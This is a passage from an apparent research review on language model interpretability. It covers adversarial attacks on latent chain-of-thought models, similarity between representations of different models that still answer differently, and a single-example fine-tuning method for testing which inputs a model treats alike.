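| SIM-CoT | 0.77 | 42.7% | 10.7% | 0.7% | 23.7% |
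| PCCoT | 0.78 | 48.3% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 30.3% |
| CoLaR | 0.89 | 27.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| RoT | 0.94 | 24.3% | 23.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The attack moved CoLaR's latent tokens less than CODI's, as measured by cosine similarity, yet inserting the attacked tokens into clean questions removed almost all of CoLaR's accuracy and less than half of CODI's. The typical similarity between different questions in each model doesn't explain this, because the attack moved CoLaR's tokens by about 30% of the gap between unrelated questions and CODI's by about 33%.

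In CoLaR, substituting clean latent tokens also restored nearly all the accuracy lost on attacked questions, so the attack works mainly by changing those tokens. In RoT, swapping the latent tokens made almost no difference in either direction. The other three models fall in between, so the attack affects their answers not only through the latent tokens, since these models can still attend to the question directly.

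Attacks on three models that reason about images barely moved the models' latent tokens, even though changes of at most 4 steps out of 255 per pixel reduced LVR's accuracy on one benchmark from 72% to less than 1%. The tokens also barely moved when the question changed, so their stability is excessive invariance rather than robustness. In SkiLa, the cosine similarity was 0.978 between clean and attacked inputs and 0.980 between different questions on another benchmark.

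These latent tokens also had little influence on the answers. Replacing LVR's latent tokens with zeros left its accuracy at 72% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. Monet was a partial exception, losing about 8 points on two of the three benchmarks when its latent tokens were replaced with zeros. The attack had targeted the model's preferred answer just before the latent tokens began, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the later reasoning does little to change that preference.

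### Similar models that answer differently

High similarity between representations doesn't guarantee matching answers either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared different language models on the same 800 reasoning problems, rather than one model on paraphrases. CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. In the middle layers, pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906).

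They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answers would be right, then applied it to other models. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that all 14 core models had solved, but there were just five such problems. It changed 5.5% of answers on 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

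Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. This is hard to establish because the probe's advantage is small. The probe also predicts whether an answer will be right, not what the answer is, so it may detect how difficult a problem looks. A model could lose that information and still give the same answer. Other interventions had much larger effects. For example, disabling a single attention head changed up to 63% of one model's answers on a set of 30 problems.

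The high CKA is also weak evidence of shared learning. Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and CKA can be high by chance when features outnumber inputs. The study shows that high similarity and different answers can occur together, but it tested deleting only one set of directions.

### Fine-tuning on one altered example

All of these methods begin by choosing activations to compare, replace or delete. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, avoid this choice by fine-tuning a model on a single altered example and testing which other inputs it then responds to differently. If the model treats two inputs alike, a change learned on one should carry over to the other. They call this method perturbation, although it changes the model's weights, not the input.

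For example, they train a model to prefer the nonsense word "glam" to "duck" in "A ___ quacks", usually in one to five steps. The loss is

log p(duck | context) − log p(glam | context)

They then measure how much the odds of "glam" against "duck" have risen in other sentences. If the odds rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 in "The ___ led her ducklings", the transfer is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. If the odds hardly change in a sentence about ducking under a branch, the model treats the two senses of "duck" differently.

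In one experiment, Rozner and Shain used the ending "-er", which has different functions in "teacher" and "taller". In RoBERTa-large, a model trained to fill in missing words, average transfer was 1.73 between words of the same type and about zero between words of different types. The AUC for this separation, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.89 for the trained model and 0.52 for an untrained copy, in which changes spread mainly between words that shared a token. The untrained copy is a useful check because some methods that search for meaningful directions in activations find them even in untrained networks.

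The fine-tuning test did not consistently separate the classes better than cosine similarity. For "-er", cosine similarity at the best layer did better in all five models, although the fine-tuning test did better in four of them when the words were single tokens. For different senses of the same word, the fine-tuning test did better than the best layer's cosine in three of the five models. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results gives cosine an advantage, but a high cosine score still wouldn't show that the model uses the distinction.

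Rozner and Shain describe the test as free of geometric assumptions. That is true of the activations, but the test has an implicit geometry of its own. Let s(x) be the log odds of the new word against the old one in context x. A small gradient step of size η on x changes the log odds in another context x′ by about

η · ∇_w s(x) · ∇_w s(x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel, applied to the log odds and multiplied by the step size. Their training takes up to five steps and uses an optimiser that rescales the gradients, so the match is approximate. The result can still depend on how the weights are scaled, because rescaling them can change what the model learns from a given step even when it leaves every output unchanged.

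The method would also suit paraphrases, which they did not test. One could train a model to give a wrong answer to one question, then measure how far the error spreads to a paraphrase, a lexical distractor and an unrelated question. The unrelated question is needed because fine-tuning may make the wrong answer more likely for every question. If the model tracks meaning, the error should spread more to the paraphrase than to the distractor. This comparison doesn't require choosing a layer, a pooling rule or a distance.

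Differences in tokens could still distort the comparison. Transfer was harder to interpret for words made of several tokens, and a paraphrase changes many tokens at once. The experiments also used only English text and fairly small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

Strong transfer wouldn't explain why a particular rewording changed the answer, because the model can extract mostly the same information from two questions and still answer them differently when the decision is close. The test also doesn't show which layer or token position made the difference. Finding that still requires patching activations from the original run into the reworded one.
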